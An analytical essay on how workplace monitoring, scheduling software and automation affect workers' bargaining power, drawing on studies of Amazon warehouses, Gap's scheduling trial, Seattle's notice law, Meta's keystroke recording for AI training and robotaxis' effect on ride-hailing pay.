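If Amazon bases its expectations on co-workers' speed, as it says, workers could lower the pace by acting together. If everyone in a building slowed down by a tenth, the ranking would stay the same and the expectations should fall. But anyone who kept up the old speed would be safer from discipline and would push someone else toward the bottom, so each worker would have a reason to undermine the slowdown. If the 2020 limit still applies, most workers are far from formal discipline, but managers also have to coach slow workers. One junior manager told the committee that her bosses confronted her if she didn't.

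A manager usually decides whether idle time leads to a warning. At a warehouse in Washington State, one worker had 48 minutes of idle time in a morning and explained that they had gone to the restroom several times. The manager excused 14 minutes, including the walk across the million-square-foot building, and the worker got a written warning for the other 34.

Cheon and Erickson found that this discretion mattered a lot to workers. They spent two years following Amazon workers' online forums and interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 states. The system sometimes logged people out or recorded work as a break, and workers then had to persuade a manager to correct the record. Two workers said it helped to be on good terms with management. Unlike Uber drivers, who often have no human boss to appeal to, Amazon warehouse workers have to satisfy both the software and a boss.

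They also had ways of fooling the software. A stower with ten copies of the same book could scan one copy and the shelf ten times, then put all ten away at once. Another worker had a friend at a nearby station stow an item for him while he was away so the system would not record him as idle. Cheon and Erickson compare such tricks to the games that the sociologist Michael Burawoy played as a factory worker, which made dull work absorbing but also helped the company meet its production goals. The tricks make a shift easier to get through, but they do not force Amazon to concede anything, because workers use them to appear to meet its targets.

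### Whether the pace injures people

The Senate staff argue that Amazon's targets make people work at an unsafe speed. They calculate that its warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. They also calculate that in each of the previous seven years, Amazon's warehouse workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as those at other companies. The 30% figure is lower partly because the industry average includes Amazon.

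Amazon objects that its warehouses should be compared with those of other large employers, since the buildings in question have 1,400 employees on average. It also reports that from 2019 to 2023 its US rate of recordable injuries, those needing more than basic first aid, fell by 28% while its deliveries got faster. It argues that injuries should have risen if speed caused them.

This argument is flawed because deliveries can get faster without employees working faster. Amazon itself attributes its faster deliveries to storing goods closer to customers and cutting out steps, neither of which necessarily makes anyone scan faster. The falling injury rate is good news for its workers, but it cannot show whether faster work causes more injuries.

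During the pandemic, Amazon temporarily stopped disciplining people for working too slowly and gave them more time off. An internal team called Project Soteria studied both changes and found that each lowered the risk of injury. According to the Senate HELP Committee, the team asked Amazon to make the changes permanent, but senior leaders refused because they worried about productivity and late deliveries.

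Stopping discipline while keeping the targets is a useful test of how much the threat of discipline matters. But the pandemic also changed who came to work, what customers ordered and how close together people stood, so the comparison depends on how well the team accounted for these changes. Amazon says its economists found the analysis flawed. It adds that a Washington State judge, after six weeks of testimony, ruled that the state had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous, and that the ruling survived an appeal. The committee relied heavily on workers who chose to come forward, so its interviews are better evidence of how the system works than of how many people it hurts.

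Injuries harm workers but don't always reduce their leverage. Some miners, for example, have been able to demand high pay for dangerous work. But an injury can weaken a worker's bargaining position if it stops her from taking another physical job. If the committee's account of Project Soteria is right, it also suggests that workers had little power to press for safer conditions. Amazon's own staff recommended a change that would have made the work safer, and the company could reject it without risking a strike.

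### Whether monitoring makes it harder to organize

*Who's Got the Power* (2026), a white paper from the Washington privacy group EPIC, uses the term "algorithmic unionbusting" for employing workplace technology to identify, coerce or remove people who organize. EPIC campaigns against the practice but admits it can be hard to identify. The most detailed case is Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, where workers voted in 2021 on joining the Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union.

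The sociologist Teke Wiggin studied the campaign using documents he requested from the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that runs union elections, and dozens of interviews with workers. According to Boguslaw (2025) in The American Prospect, Wiggin found that Amazon sent anti-union messages through the devices and phone app it already used to manage work. Workers could hardly turn the app off because they needed it for shift changes, overtime offers and pay records. Some workers also thought that questions on their devices were meant to find out who supported the union.

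During the campaign, Amazon held meetings at which managers argued against the union. Staff scanned workers at these meetings to check their efficiency and disciplinary records. A worker considering asking an awkward question would have known that the company could see her records.

Amazon also made the job easier for a time. It enforced its targets less strictly, stopped automatically dismissing people who missed them, and brought in human resources staff after workers complained that nobody answered their questions. Wiggin calls this "algorithmic slack-cutting". A company that enforces discipline through software can relax it across a whole building within days and tighten it again after the vote.

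This concession is also evidence that the workers had some leverage, because Amazon had nothing to gain from easing its targets unless it feared losing the vote. The threat of a union got workers a slower pace for a few weeks, after complaints had failed to. To keep the slower pace, they would have needed a contract, or at least a threat that lasted beyond the election.

Wiggin also describes surveillance outside the warehouse. Stress at work had led workers to join online groups, where they shared complaints and ways around the tracking system. An Amazon program monitored more than 43 Facebook groups, most of them nominally private, for planned strikes and protests. Some workers told Wiggin that the company had fired people for posts about working conditions.

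The union lost by 1,798 votes to 738, with 5,867 people eligible to vote. The result doesn't prove, as Boguslaw thinks it does, that Amazon's system of surveillance and discipline is highly effective, because nobody knows how the vote would have gone without the software. New Labor Forum's *It'll Take a Movement* (2021) describes other difficulties. The warehouse had opened during the pandemic, few workers knew each other, and the union had to rely on phone calls and Zoom instead of mass meetings. Labor board officials later called for a new election over claims that Amazon had illegally influenced the vote. American employers also defeated unions with compulsory meetings and threats long before they had scanners.

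The monitoring may still have made it harder for workers to get to know each other. The workers Cheon and Erickson interviewed rarely traded advice with co-workers in person, because they worked at isolated stations and had to keep scanning. Cheon and Erickson found little collective action, but say Amazon's efforts to block unions could explain this as well as the software could. They also cite a study by Craig Gent in which a small group of warehouse workers coordinated a slowdown.

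Close monitoring can also give workers a reason to organize. The Senate staff write that complaints about targets and injuries have been the basis of organizing efforts at Amazon warehouses in New York, Kentucky, Florida, Alabama and Missouri. Monitoring may therefore make more workers want a union while making it harder for them to form one. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to compare organizing in similar warehouses that track workers more and less closely, but the Bessemer study covers only one.

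### What high turnover does to each side

Many people respond to a punishing job by leaving it. The New York Times estimated in 2021 that turnover among Amazon's hourly workers was about 150% a year, which means more of them left in a year than the company employed at any one time.

Turnover on this scale makes organizing harder. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 workers, a tenth of them leave each month, and the company replaces them. If 400 sign cards supporting a union, about 213 of those signers will still be there six months later (400 × 0.9⁶). Support will have dropped from 40% to 21% of the workforce without anyone changing their mind. A union needs 30% to ask the labor board for an election, so it has to keep signing up new workers to stay above that threshold.

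Turnover also makes it harder for the company to hire. In 2022, Jason Del Rey of the news site Recode reported on an internal Amazon memo from 2021, which warned that the company would run out of people to hire for its US warehouses by 2024 if it carried on as usual. Like Uber's efforts to recruit drivers, the warning shows that Amazon still depended on human labor, even though it already used many robots.

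Amazon seems to have kept its warehouses staffed despite the predicted shortage. The Senate HELP Committee counted more than 740,000 workers in Amazon's US warehouses in 2023. But the memo shows how people who quit one by one can put pressure on a company without meaning to. In the bargaining formula, a shortage of recruits lowers the firm's fallback, because replacing a worker takes longer and costs more. The firm may then have to raise pay, dismiss fewer people or make the job more bearable.

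Strikers, unlike workers who quit, can offer to return if the company meets a specific demand, such as a slower pace. If resignations lead the company to improve the job, the company chooses what to improve, and the benefit goes to workers who stay or are hired later. It might prefer to raise the starting wage and keep its targets, since a higher wage attracts recruits who have not yet experienced the pace.

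### When managers do not aim at surveillance

Wiggin's study is about a company using its systems against a union, but workers can also lose leverage when managers introduce software for other reasons. In *Between control and participation*, Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2024) studied a German logistics company that recorded its workers' movements to improve how it organized the work. They conclude that the system centralized knowledge and disempowered workers, even though managers did not set out to watch individuals.

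German workers had more protection than Amazon's. Employers in Germany need the consent of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology that can monitor performance. The council can also review new systems for stress and for risks to workers' data. Krzywdzinski and colleagues think these rights make managers more likely to use data to fix faults in the process, such as breakdowns and bottlenecks, than to make people work harder.

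Workers can lose leverage even if their managers' aims are harmless, because some of that leverage comes from knowledge the workers can withhold. Suppose an experienced worker knows which loading bay clogs up on Fridays and how to route goods around it. Work slows down when she is away on a Friday, so her manager has a reason to keep her happy. If the company records everyone's movements and an engineer works out the same route from the data, a new recruit can follow it from a screen. The company still needs someone to move the goods, but it loses less if the experienced worker leaves.

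The recording cannot capture everything, and Krzywdzinski and colleagues stress that such systems depend on knowledge from engineers, data specialists and above all the workers. Workers therefore have some leverage while the company is building the system, because they can refuse to explain what the data mean or insist on something in return. They may have less once the system includes their explanations. A works council that only asks whether managers will use the data to punish people could approve such a system and overlook this possible loss.

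### How scheduling software moves risk to workers

Scheduling software for shops divides the day into short intervals, often 15 or 30 minutes, and uses past sales and other data to forecast how many customers will arrive in each one. It converts the forecast into the number of staff needed, then looks for the cheapest set of shifts that provides that many. If the forecast changes, the manager can change the shifts.

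Suppose a storm lowers a shop's demand forecast for next week, so it needs 20 fewer hours of work at $15 an hour. If the staff have fixed schedules, the shop pays $300 for hours when they have little to do. If it can change the schedules, it might cut four hours from each of five people, which shifts the $300 cost to them at $60 each. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* calls this practice just-in-time scheduling and notes that it falls disproportionately on women of color.

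In a representative 2016 survey cited in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018), 80% of American hourly workers said their hours varied from week to week, by an average of 38% of their usual hours. Only 17% said they decided how many hours they worked, and 28% got three days' notice or less. In a separate survey of early-career retail workers, the share reporting varying hours was higher, at 87%, and 44% said their employer alone decided when they worked. These surveys don't show how many of the schedules came from software.

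The Shift Project, run by the sociologists Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett, surveys workers at large retail and food-service companies, recruiting them through advertisements on social media. In a 2019 study of about 28,000 of these workers, those with unstable schedules were more likely to be distressed, sleep badly and be unhappy. These problems were more strongly associated with unstable schedules than with low pay, mainly because of conflict between work and the rest of life. But people with unstable schedules may differ from others in ways the survey missed, and workers who answer an advertisement about work may have more complaints than those who don't.

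Such schedules could also reduce workers' leverage. A woman who must keep every evening free in case her manager needs her can't easily take a second job, so she has less to fall back on if she leaves or loses this one. Her manager can also punish her by cutting her hours, which is quicker than dismissing her and leaves no clear decision to challenge. Neither the national surveys nor the 2019 study tested whether managers use schedules this way.

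### Whether shops need unstable schedules

Retailers generally assume they have to vary workers' hours to stay profitable. If they are right, stable schedules would leave less money to share, and even workers with a lot of leverage might not insist on them. Williams and colleagues tested this assumption with a randomized trial at the clothing chain Gap.

The trial ran from November 2015 to August 2016 in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago. The researchers randomly chose 19 of these to try more stable scheduling, while the other nine served as controls. Gap had just told all its US stores to publish schedules two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts, which a manager could cancel a few hours before they started. The control stores followed these rules too, so the trial tested only what the 19 stores did in addition:

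- Workers could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager.
- Shifts started and ended at more regular times.
- Workers had more similar shifts from week to week.
- A core group of part-timers got a soft guarantee of at least 20 hours a week.
- Some stores got extra staff at times when the researchers' analysis suggested that more staff would raise sales.

Schedules became only modestly more stable, but median sales rose by 7% in the 19 stores, and sales per hour of work rose by 5%, or $6.20. Williams and colleagues estimate that the changes brought in $2.9 million in extra revenue over 35 weeks. The direct cost was about $31,200 for the extra staff, though managers also had to spend time on the changes.

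The researchers later published a fuller analysis in *Management Science*. According to Equitable Growth, the analysis estimated that productivity rose 5.1%, from 3.3% higher sales and 1.8% lower labor costs. This estimate compares all 19 stores with the nine controls, whether or not the managers followed through. A second estimate, 16.4%, accounts for how fully each store made the changes, but it is less trustworthy because it requires stronger assumptions.

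Workers in the 19 stores sold more to the customers who came in and were late less often. A manager explained that someone who worked every Tuesday knew which signs to put up for the Tuesday promotion. Experienced staff were more likely to stay, although overall retention did not change.

The trial also found that changes in the number of visitors explained only 30% of the variation in stores' weekly paid hours. Managers blamed headquarters for much of the rest, especially inaccurate information about deliveries, last-minute changes to promotions, and visits from company leaders. Better forecasts of customer numbers would not solve these problems.

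The trial covered only 28 stores, all from one chain that volunteered and gave $50,000 toward the study. Because the stores made several changes together, the gain from stable hours can't be separated from the gain from extra staff. The trial does show that at least one large retailer could make schedules steadier without losing money, but not that hours could be completely stable, since a good deal of instability remained in all the stores.

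This result fits poorly with the view that unstable schedules only move money from workers to firms. In Guy and Skott's model, a firm may profit from technology that lowers output if the technology also lets it pay workers less. But at Gap, the stores with steadier schedules sold more and spent less on labor, so the old schedules were probably costing the company money as well as making life harder for its staff. Williams and colleagues suggest that retailers did not know how much their usual practices cost them. A payroll budget shows the hours a manager saves by sending someone home, but not the sales lost because a tired or inexperienced person was on the shop floor.

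Gap might have found this out sooner if its workers had had more leverage. If headquarters had to pay staff extra each time it changed a promotion at the last minute, it would have a reason to plan better. Instead, most of the inconvenience fell on people who could not refuse it. Managers can keep up a practice that is bad for both sides because they bear only part of the harm.

Despite these results, Gap did not adopt the whole program. HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds* reported that the company had not committed to stable scheduling. When the trial ended, Gap cut the required notice for schedules from two weeks to ten days, and its staff had no contract that could have prevented this. The company may have had good reasons to hesitate, since Williams and colleagues acknowledge that extending the program to every store might have required upgrading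 or replacing its software.

### What happened when Seattle required notice

In July 2017, Seattle began requiring retail and food-service companies with at least 500 employees worldwide to give workers two weeks' notice of their schedules and to pay them extra for most later changes. On their own, Gap's workers could not make the company pay extra for last-minute changes.

Harknett, Schneider and Véronique Irwin evaluated the law in 2021. They surveyed workers in Seattle and in comparison cities before and after it took effect, then asked whether schedules improved more in Seattle than elsewhere. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed everywhere at once, such as a national fall in unemployment. For example, if the share of workers with two weeks' notice rose by 15 percentage points in Seattle and by 5 in the other cities, the method would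 credit the law with 10. (These figures are made up to show the arithmetic.)

They found that the law made schedules more predictable, and that workers became happier, slept better and were more financially secure. This is stronger evidence than the Shift Project's earlier survey, because the change in schedules came from the law rather than from differences between workers or jobs. Other changes that happened only in Seattle could still have affected the result. For example, the city was also raising its minimum wage in these years, which could have improved workers' finances on its own.

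### Evidence of harm and evidence of lost leverage

The best causal evidence is about scheduling. The Gap trial measured the effect of steadier hours on sales and labor costs, and the Seattle study measured the effect of a scheduling law on workers' well-being. Neither measured whether workers could win more from their employers afterwards. A shop assistant in Seattle who sleeps better and can pay her bills may find it easier to look for a better job or risk speaking up, but the study did not test this.

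Warehouse research addresses bargaining power more directly, but its designs are weaker. Wiggin studied how an employer used its software during a union campaign, but had no similar campaign without the software for comparison. More data, including Amazon's own, supports the link between work pace and injuries, but that link is evidence of harm rather than lost leverage. Monitoring could leave workers worse off by making them work faster without reducing their ability to organize.

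How long improvements lasted is better evidence of leverage than how bad conditions were. Amazon eased its targets when a union threatened to win a vote, and it could tighten them once the threat had passed. Gap's management shortened the notice period after the trial. In Seattle, employers must pay for late shift changes, whatever their managers prefer. The workers in Bessemer and at Gap had no comparable way to keep their gains.

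Most of the work at both companies would have stopped if these workers had all stayed home, so any leverage they lost to scanners and scheduling software came from the companies' closer control over them rather than from a reduced need for their labor.

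## Does closer monitoring help firms replace workers?

Call centers have recorded their agents for decades, mostly to check how they treat customers. The same recordings can now train software to answer the calls. If firms can reuse monitoring records like this, closer control today could help them replace workers later, and the evidence from gig work and warehouses would be more directly relevant to whether workers and citizens will lose leverage.

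In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) describe how closer monitoring could help firms replace workers. They combine a model of wage bargaining with a survey experiment on American workers, but neither measures whether any firm has replaced workers. They label the draft preliminary and incomplete.

### How records of work can lower pay

In the model, a firm and its workers bargain over pay twice. During the first period, each worker decides how much of her know-how to reveal while doing the job, and the firm trains an AI system on records of her work. When they bargain again, the firm can use that system instead if it cannot agree on pay with a worker.

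The firm can't simply buy a worker's know-how, because it doesn't know what she knows until it has recorded her. It also can't commit in the first period to what it will pay in the second. A worker who does her job well therefore gives the firm a record of her know-how that it can use against her in the next round of pay talks.

The worker in the earlier example brings in $30 an hour and could get $14 elsewhere. She earns $22 if the firm would make nothing without her. Suppose a system trained on her work lets the firm make $10 in the same hour without her, after paying for computing. The surplus from employing her shrinks to $30 − $14 − $10 = $6. Her half is $3, so her wage falls to $14 + $3 = $17.

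| Firm makes without her | Surplus from employing her | Her wage | Firm makes in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $16 | $22 | $8 |
| $10 | $6 | $17 | $13 |
| $16 | $0 | $14 | $16 |
| $20 | below zero | no job | $20 |

She keeps the job until the firm can make more than $16 without her, so employment statistics would show none of the fall in her pay from $22 to $14.

The result depends on the assumption that the AI never makes the worker better at her job. In the model, the firm gets either her output or the AI's, whichever is larger. Real systems sometimes do improve workers' performance. Cullen and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond on customer service, where a firm can use AI to share its best agents' skills with less skilled ones and make them more productive. If the system that gives the firm its $10 fallback also raised the worker's output to $40, the surplus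 would be $40 − $14 − $10 = $16, and she would earn $22 as before. Her pay falls only if the system adds more to what the firm makes without her than to what it makes with her.

Such a system threatens the best agents more than novices. It probably adds little to what the best agents can do, but it lets a novice do much of the same work. Cullen and colleagues say that the firm's fallback in their model can be either AI alone or a novice assisted by AI. A firm with AI-assisted novices has more power over its experts, but it would still have nobody to take calls if the novices stopped working too. The model therefore covers some cases of control as well as replacement.

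In a 2025 essay for the Yale Law Journal Forum, Ajunwa uses the term "captured capital" for the coercive collection and use of workers' data to automate their work and ultimately displace them. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) describes something narrower. Workers keep their knowledge and judgment, but whatever they have put into the firm's AI systems may remain available to the firm after they leave. This weakens their threat to quit, as in the earlier example of the worker who knew which loading bay clogged up.

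### Whether workers would hold back what they know

Workers who see this coming have a reason to reveal less. They can avoid writing things down, use private chat accounts, or do part of the job where nobody records it. In the model, concealing their work takes effort and usually makes them less productive in the meantime.

If workers in the model could hide their know-how at no loss to themselves, they would reveal none of it in the first period. The firm would then produce nothing in that period and have no useful AI in the next. Both sides would be worse off than if the technology did not exist. Such a firm would gain by promising not to train AI on its workers' records, if they believed the promise.

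Workers have less reason to hide their know-how as more of their colleagues reveal theirs. If nine agents in a team of ten have already shown the system how to calm an angry customer, the tenth protects very little by keeping her methods to herself, and hiding them still takes effort.

To find out how real workers might respond, Cullen and colleagues recruited 1,039 US workers through the survey site Prolific in early 2025. They randomly showed each worker one of two videos, both about two minutes long. Both described AI handling customer calls, filing expense reports and making slides, but only one explained that firms can train such systems on records of their employees' work. The researchers then asked how willing the workers were to share various things with their employer.

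| Share unwilling to | Saw video without training data | Saw video with training data |
|---|---|---|
| Give a recorded demonstration of their skills | 12% | 15% |
| Document their work in detail | 10% | 14% |
| Accept additional monitoring | 20% | 24% |
| Share work-related messages from personal accounts | 18% | 24% |
| Share their personal AI prompts | 18% | 24% |

*The last two rows cover only people who said they had such material.*

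On average, refusals rose by about a third, from 13% to 17%. The overall increase is statistically significant at the 5% level, but of the five items, only documentation shows a significant increase on its own. Most people in both groups did not refuse. The video had no clear effect on whether they said they would work more slowly or less well under monitoring.

These answers describe intentions, but the researchers also tested behavior by asking for permission to use people's answers from that day's survey to train an AI system that could imitate survey respondents. Such a system could compete with many of the participants, who earn extra income from surveys. Among those who had seen the video that left out training data, 95% agreed, compared with 92% of the others. That difference is only marginally significant, so knowing about the threat did little to change what people did.

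The sample also contains few workers like those in the research on algorithmic management. Nearly three-quarters of participants managed someone, and fewer than 1% worked in transport or moving goods. The experiment is more relevant to office staff, whom Drago and Laine expect firms to replace first. These workers have know-how worth capturing, since more than 80% of participants said they knew things about dealing with clients or managing projects that their employer had never recorded.

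### Why owning one's own data may not be enough

The people who learned how firms can use their records were then asked about three policies. The most popular would let each worker decide whether her employer could train AI on her data, and at what price. The draft reports support for it as about 70% in one place and 64% in another. About 46% liked letting workers decide jointly and share the proceeds, and a similar share liked a ban on using work data to develop AI.

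Cullen and colleagues think that letting each worker sell her own records could leave workers worse off than if the AI did not exist. Suppose three agents each bring in $30 an hour and know the same things, so any one agent's records are enough to train the system that gives the firm its $10 fallback. If one agent refuses to sell her records, the firm can train the system on the other two agents' records. It still has the $10 fallback when it bargains with her, so she earns $17. Her records add nothing to the system, so the firm has no reason to pay for them. The same is true of the other two agents' records.

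If the three agents own their records jointly and bargain together, the firm has neither workers nor an AI system when they refuse. Its fallback is zero, and each agent earns $22. If the system were better than some of the agents, they could also claim a share of the extra output.

Individual ownership works better when workers know different things. If leaving out one agent's records cut the system's value from $10 to $6, the surplus from a deal with her would be $30 − $14 − $6 = $10, and she would earn $19. A specialist whose methods nobody else uses might earn a lot by selling her own data, while a worker in a routine job would get little for hers.

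The experiment illustrates the problem on a small scale. Participants named the payment they would want for a 100-minute survey designed to train an AI system. People who had seen the video without training data asked for an average of $49 if they received no warning, and $37 if the researchers had warned them that they might use other people's data if the price was too high. People who had seen the other video asked for somewhat more in both cases, but these differences could be due to chance.

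Joint ownership has its own difficulties. Workers could disagree about how to divide the money, since an expert's records may be worth much more than a beginner's. Employers could object that the records also contain customers' information and depend on equipment the firm paid for. The model also doesn't account for workers at other companies who do the same job. The firm may be able to buy a system trained on their records, and joint ownership at one workplace would then fail for much the same reason that individual ownership fails within it.

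### What kinds of records can train AI

Much of the data that warehouses collect by monitoring workers is poor material for training robots to replace them. Amazon's scan log records that a worker shelved an item nine seconds after the last one, but not how she found space for it or kept the pile from falling over. In a quiz on how developers build AI, Cullen and colleagues asked what would best teach a robot to pick items in a warehouse. They counted video of experienced workers as the correct answer and data tracking every worker's location as a wrong one.

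The most common form of monitoring in their survey, tracking performance measures, was also of this less useful kind, because a score lets a manager rank people but doesn't show an AI system how to do the work. Among participants, 82% said their employer tracked such measures, while 49% reported video monitoring, 35% audio monitoring and 26% screenshots or screen recordings.

Scores become more useful when a firm combines them with recordings. AI developers often ask a call center for conversations handled by its best agents, to use as training data. The call center can identify those agents because it already rates everyone. In this case, software that a firm bought to control its workers does help it train AI.

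Meta has gone further and recorded its staff specifically to train AI. In April 2026, it told employees in the United States that it was installing software to capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in certain work apps, along with occasional images of their screens. According to *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a Reuters report in The Irish Times on the company's internal memos, Meta wanted to build AI agents that perform work tasks on their own, but its existing models had trouble with things like drop-down menus and keyboard shortcuts.

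A fuller version of the report, iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*, quotes a memo from Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. He imagined a company in which "our agents primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them. The agents would detect where people had felt the need to step in, and do better the next time. If this worked, employees' corrections would gradually make the agents need fewer of them.

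Meta said it would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance. If it kept to this, the program recorded work closely without using the records to discipline anyone, whereas Amazon uses records of warehouse work for discipline. Employees could still lose leverage if the models helped Meta replace them, even if managers never looked at their keystrokes.

The recordings may also affect other companies' workers more than Meta's own. A Meta engineer's leverage doesn't come from knowing how to choose from a drop-down menu, but a payroll clerk spends much of her day on such steps. If Meta sold an agent that had learned these steps, her employer could use it without having monitored her.

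*Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) cites a BBC report that, after more than 1,500 people signed a petition against the program, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the company paused the program altogether later in June, after it had exposed sensitive data to the whole company. The petition shows that staff could still win concessions from Meta by acting together, although the pause followed a security failure.

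### What robotaxis have done to drivers' pay

Passengers in several American cities can now book a car with no driver, so ride-hailing is the closest thing to a test of how replacement affects pay. It cannot show whether monitoring leads to replacement, because Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, developed its cars using its own test vehicles and did not need the records Uber keeps on its drivers.

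Robotaxis already have a noticeable share of the ride-hailing market in some cities. In June 2026, Waymo had an estimated 15% of the value of ride-hailing bookings in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and 16% in Phoenix, according to YipitData figures cited in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Across California, Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in September, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

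Gridwise, a company that analyzes gig drivers' earnings, compared pay in four robotaxi cities with the national average. The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* gives Gridwise's figures for the year to July 2025.

| | Change in hourly pay | Change in share of time spent with passengers |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −3.1% |
| Austin | −5.3% | +1.3% |
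| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −8.6% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | +1.4% |
| United States | +1.0% | −2.9% |

The pay figures seem to fit the forecast that drivers will keep their work but earn less once a machine can do it, though the second column makes this explanation less convincing. If robotaxis were taking their passengers, drivers should have spent more time waiting. That happened in Los Angeles, but drivers in Austin and Phoenix were slightly busier than before. Austin also had only about 100 Waymo cars at the time, which seems too few to lower pay across the city by 5%.

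Some of the fall may have come from the platforms cutting incentives. Incentive payments per trip dropped by 47% nationally and by more than 64% in Los Angeles and Phoenix. A company might cut incentives because robotaxis make it less dependent on drivers, or because it already has more drivers than it needs.

A later report suggests the same but is just as hard to interpret. Gridwise (2026) reported in January that hourly pay had fallen over the previous year in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, while rising about 2% nationally. Pay did not fall in Austin or Atlanta, the other two robotaxi cities in the report. Trips per hour fell by 5.3% in the robotaxi cities, about twice the national decline. Gridwise's chief executive said it was "still early" to judge the effect.

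Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, which uses data to the second quarter of 2026, found that the platforms' typical share of the fare fell by 17.6% over two years in the five robotaxi cities and rose by 6.9% in the rest of the country. In the robotaxi cities, bonuses rose from $0.50 to $1.43 per trip and a separate category of incentive pay fell from $0.41 to $0.18, so drivers gained a net $0.70 per trip from the two.

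The change was largest in San Francisco. Passengers there paid a median of $16.95 per trip in both years, but the median platform fee dropped from $3.10 to $1.64. Drivers earned 16% more per quarter. They may have earned more per hour, worked longer hours or both, so the earlier fall in hourly pay has not necessarily reversed. In Los Angeles, drivers have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026), which also uses Gridwise's data.

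Gridwise warns that its comparison cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other things happening in these markets. The five cities are large, and all but Atlanta are in the West or Southwest, so they could differ from the rest of the country. New local rules, insurance costs or an influx of drivers could each change pay or fees. A better study would compare neighborhoods just inside and just outside Waymo's service area, before and after it opened. The iXBT article notes that public data do not yet cover drivers' trips, hours and net hourly pay for the same areas, so nobody can say how many jobs or how much income drivers have lost to robotaxis.

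Academic research describes possible mechanisms more than it measures effects. Maryland Smith (2026), the University of Maryland's business school, describes a study in which a robotaxi company enters with low prices and Uber and Lyft have to match them. Lower prices attract more passengers, which increases congestion and can make everyone wait longer. A working paper by Castro, Gao and Martin, reported in UCLA Anderson Review, suggests that a badly managed shift to robotaxis could lower drivers' income and make service worse.

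### Who owns the robotaxis

Whether robotaxis weaken drivers' leverage over Uber depends partly on who controls the cars. If Waymo takes passengers from Uber through its own app, each hour of a driver's work brings in less money, so her pay may fall. But Uber still has no rides to sell if its drivers stay home. It may even need them more, because a passenger who waits too long can switch to Waymo. This could explain why Uber would accept a lower fee and pay higher bonuses in San Francisco.

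Robotaxis on Uber's own app are different, because Uber could keep sending them out during a strike. Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta have been available only through Uber, an arrangement that will end in January 2028, according to Observer's *Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi Ramps Up Robotaxi Deals as Freight Revenue Jumps* (2026). Yet the typical share that platforms took from drivers fell by 29% in Atlanta and 18% in Austin, more than in Los Angeles or Phoenix. If control of the cars were the main factor, platforms should have taken a larger share there.

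That may be because Uber still has very few robotaxis. It expects to have about 700 fully driverless vehicles on its app by the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 in 2027. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Uber paid about 8.8 million drivers in one quarter of 2025. Even if each robotaxi did the work of several drivers, the fleet would do little to reduce the effect of a large strike.

Costs could also slow replacement. An analyst told Observer that robotaxi companies have yet to prove that running a fleet is cheaper than paying drivers. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. An Uber driver pays for the miles she drives without a passenger, while a company that owns its cars has to pay for those miles itself. Uber's control over drivers therefore makes them harder to replace in one respect, because a robotaxi has to compete with people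 who supply their own cars and wait without pay.

Robotaxis still need human workers. The Daily Upside's *The Gig's Up* cites a George Washington University study that estimated switching to robotaxis could cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%. Leah Kaplan, who worked on the study, points out in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) that people easily forget what drivers do besides driving. Someone still has to clean and charge the cars and help when one gets stuck. If those workers all stayed home, the fleet would soon stop. There would be fewer of them than there are drivers today, and they might find it easier to organize, although they could also be easier to replace.

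### Whether the job cuts of 2026 are evidence of replacement

Large technology companies have cut many office jobs while investing in AI. According to iTnews, Meta planned to lay off 10% of its staff worldwide from May 2026, Amazon had cut 30,000 corporate employees (nearly a tenth of its white-collar workforce), and the payments company Block had dismissed almost half its staff. These cuts show that the companies expect to manage with fewer people, but they don't show that AI is doing the work of those who left. A company may also cut jobs because it hired too many people or wants to spend the money on data centers.

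Meta's keystroke recordings are very unlikely to have caused its layoffs, because the company announced the recordings only a month before the layoffs were due to start. Any link between the two would appear later, for instance if Meta did not refill jobs made up of the tasks it had recorded.

Amazon also cut corporate staff, although it monitors its warehouse workers much more closely. That fits Drago and Laine's prediction that replacement will start in offices. Firms may not need to monitor office workers closely to replace them, since the workers' emails, code and documents already record much of what they do.

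## Can law and organizing restore workers' leverage?

Meta's staff petitioned for a way to pause keystroke recording and got it, but the company remained free to withdraw that option. Employers find it harder to withdraw rights guaranteed by law or a signed contract. If laws and unions can reverse what workers have lost under algorithmic management, these cases do not show an irreversible loss of leverage.

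It also matters whether a remedy depends on the firm needing its workers. A strike does, but a minimum wage can raise the pay of people who could never have won a strike, because legislators passed it and courts enforce it.

### The first global treaty on platform work

On June 12, 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions all vote, adopted Convention 193. It covers people who work through digital platforms, whether they are employees or self-employed. Under the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), countries that ratify it must make platforms:

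- tell workers before they start, and also their representatives, about automated systems that monitor or evaluate work or generate decisions about it, and how far these affect working conditions or access to work
- explain in writing, if a worker asks, any significant automated decision that harms her working arrangements or access to work
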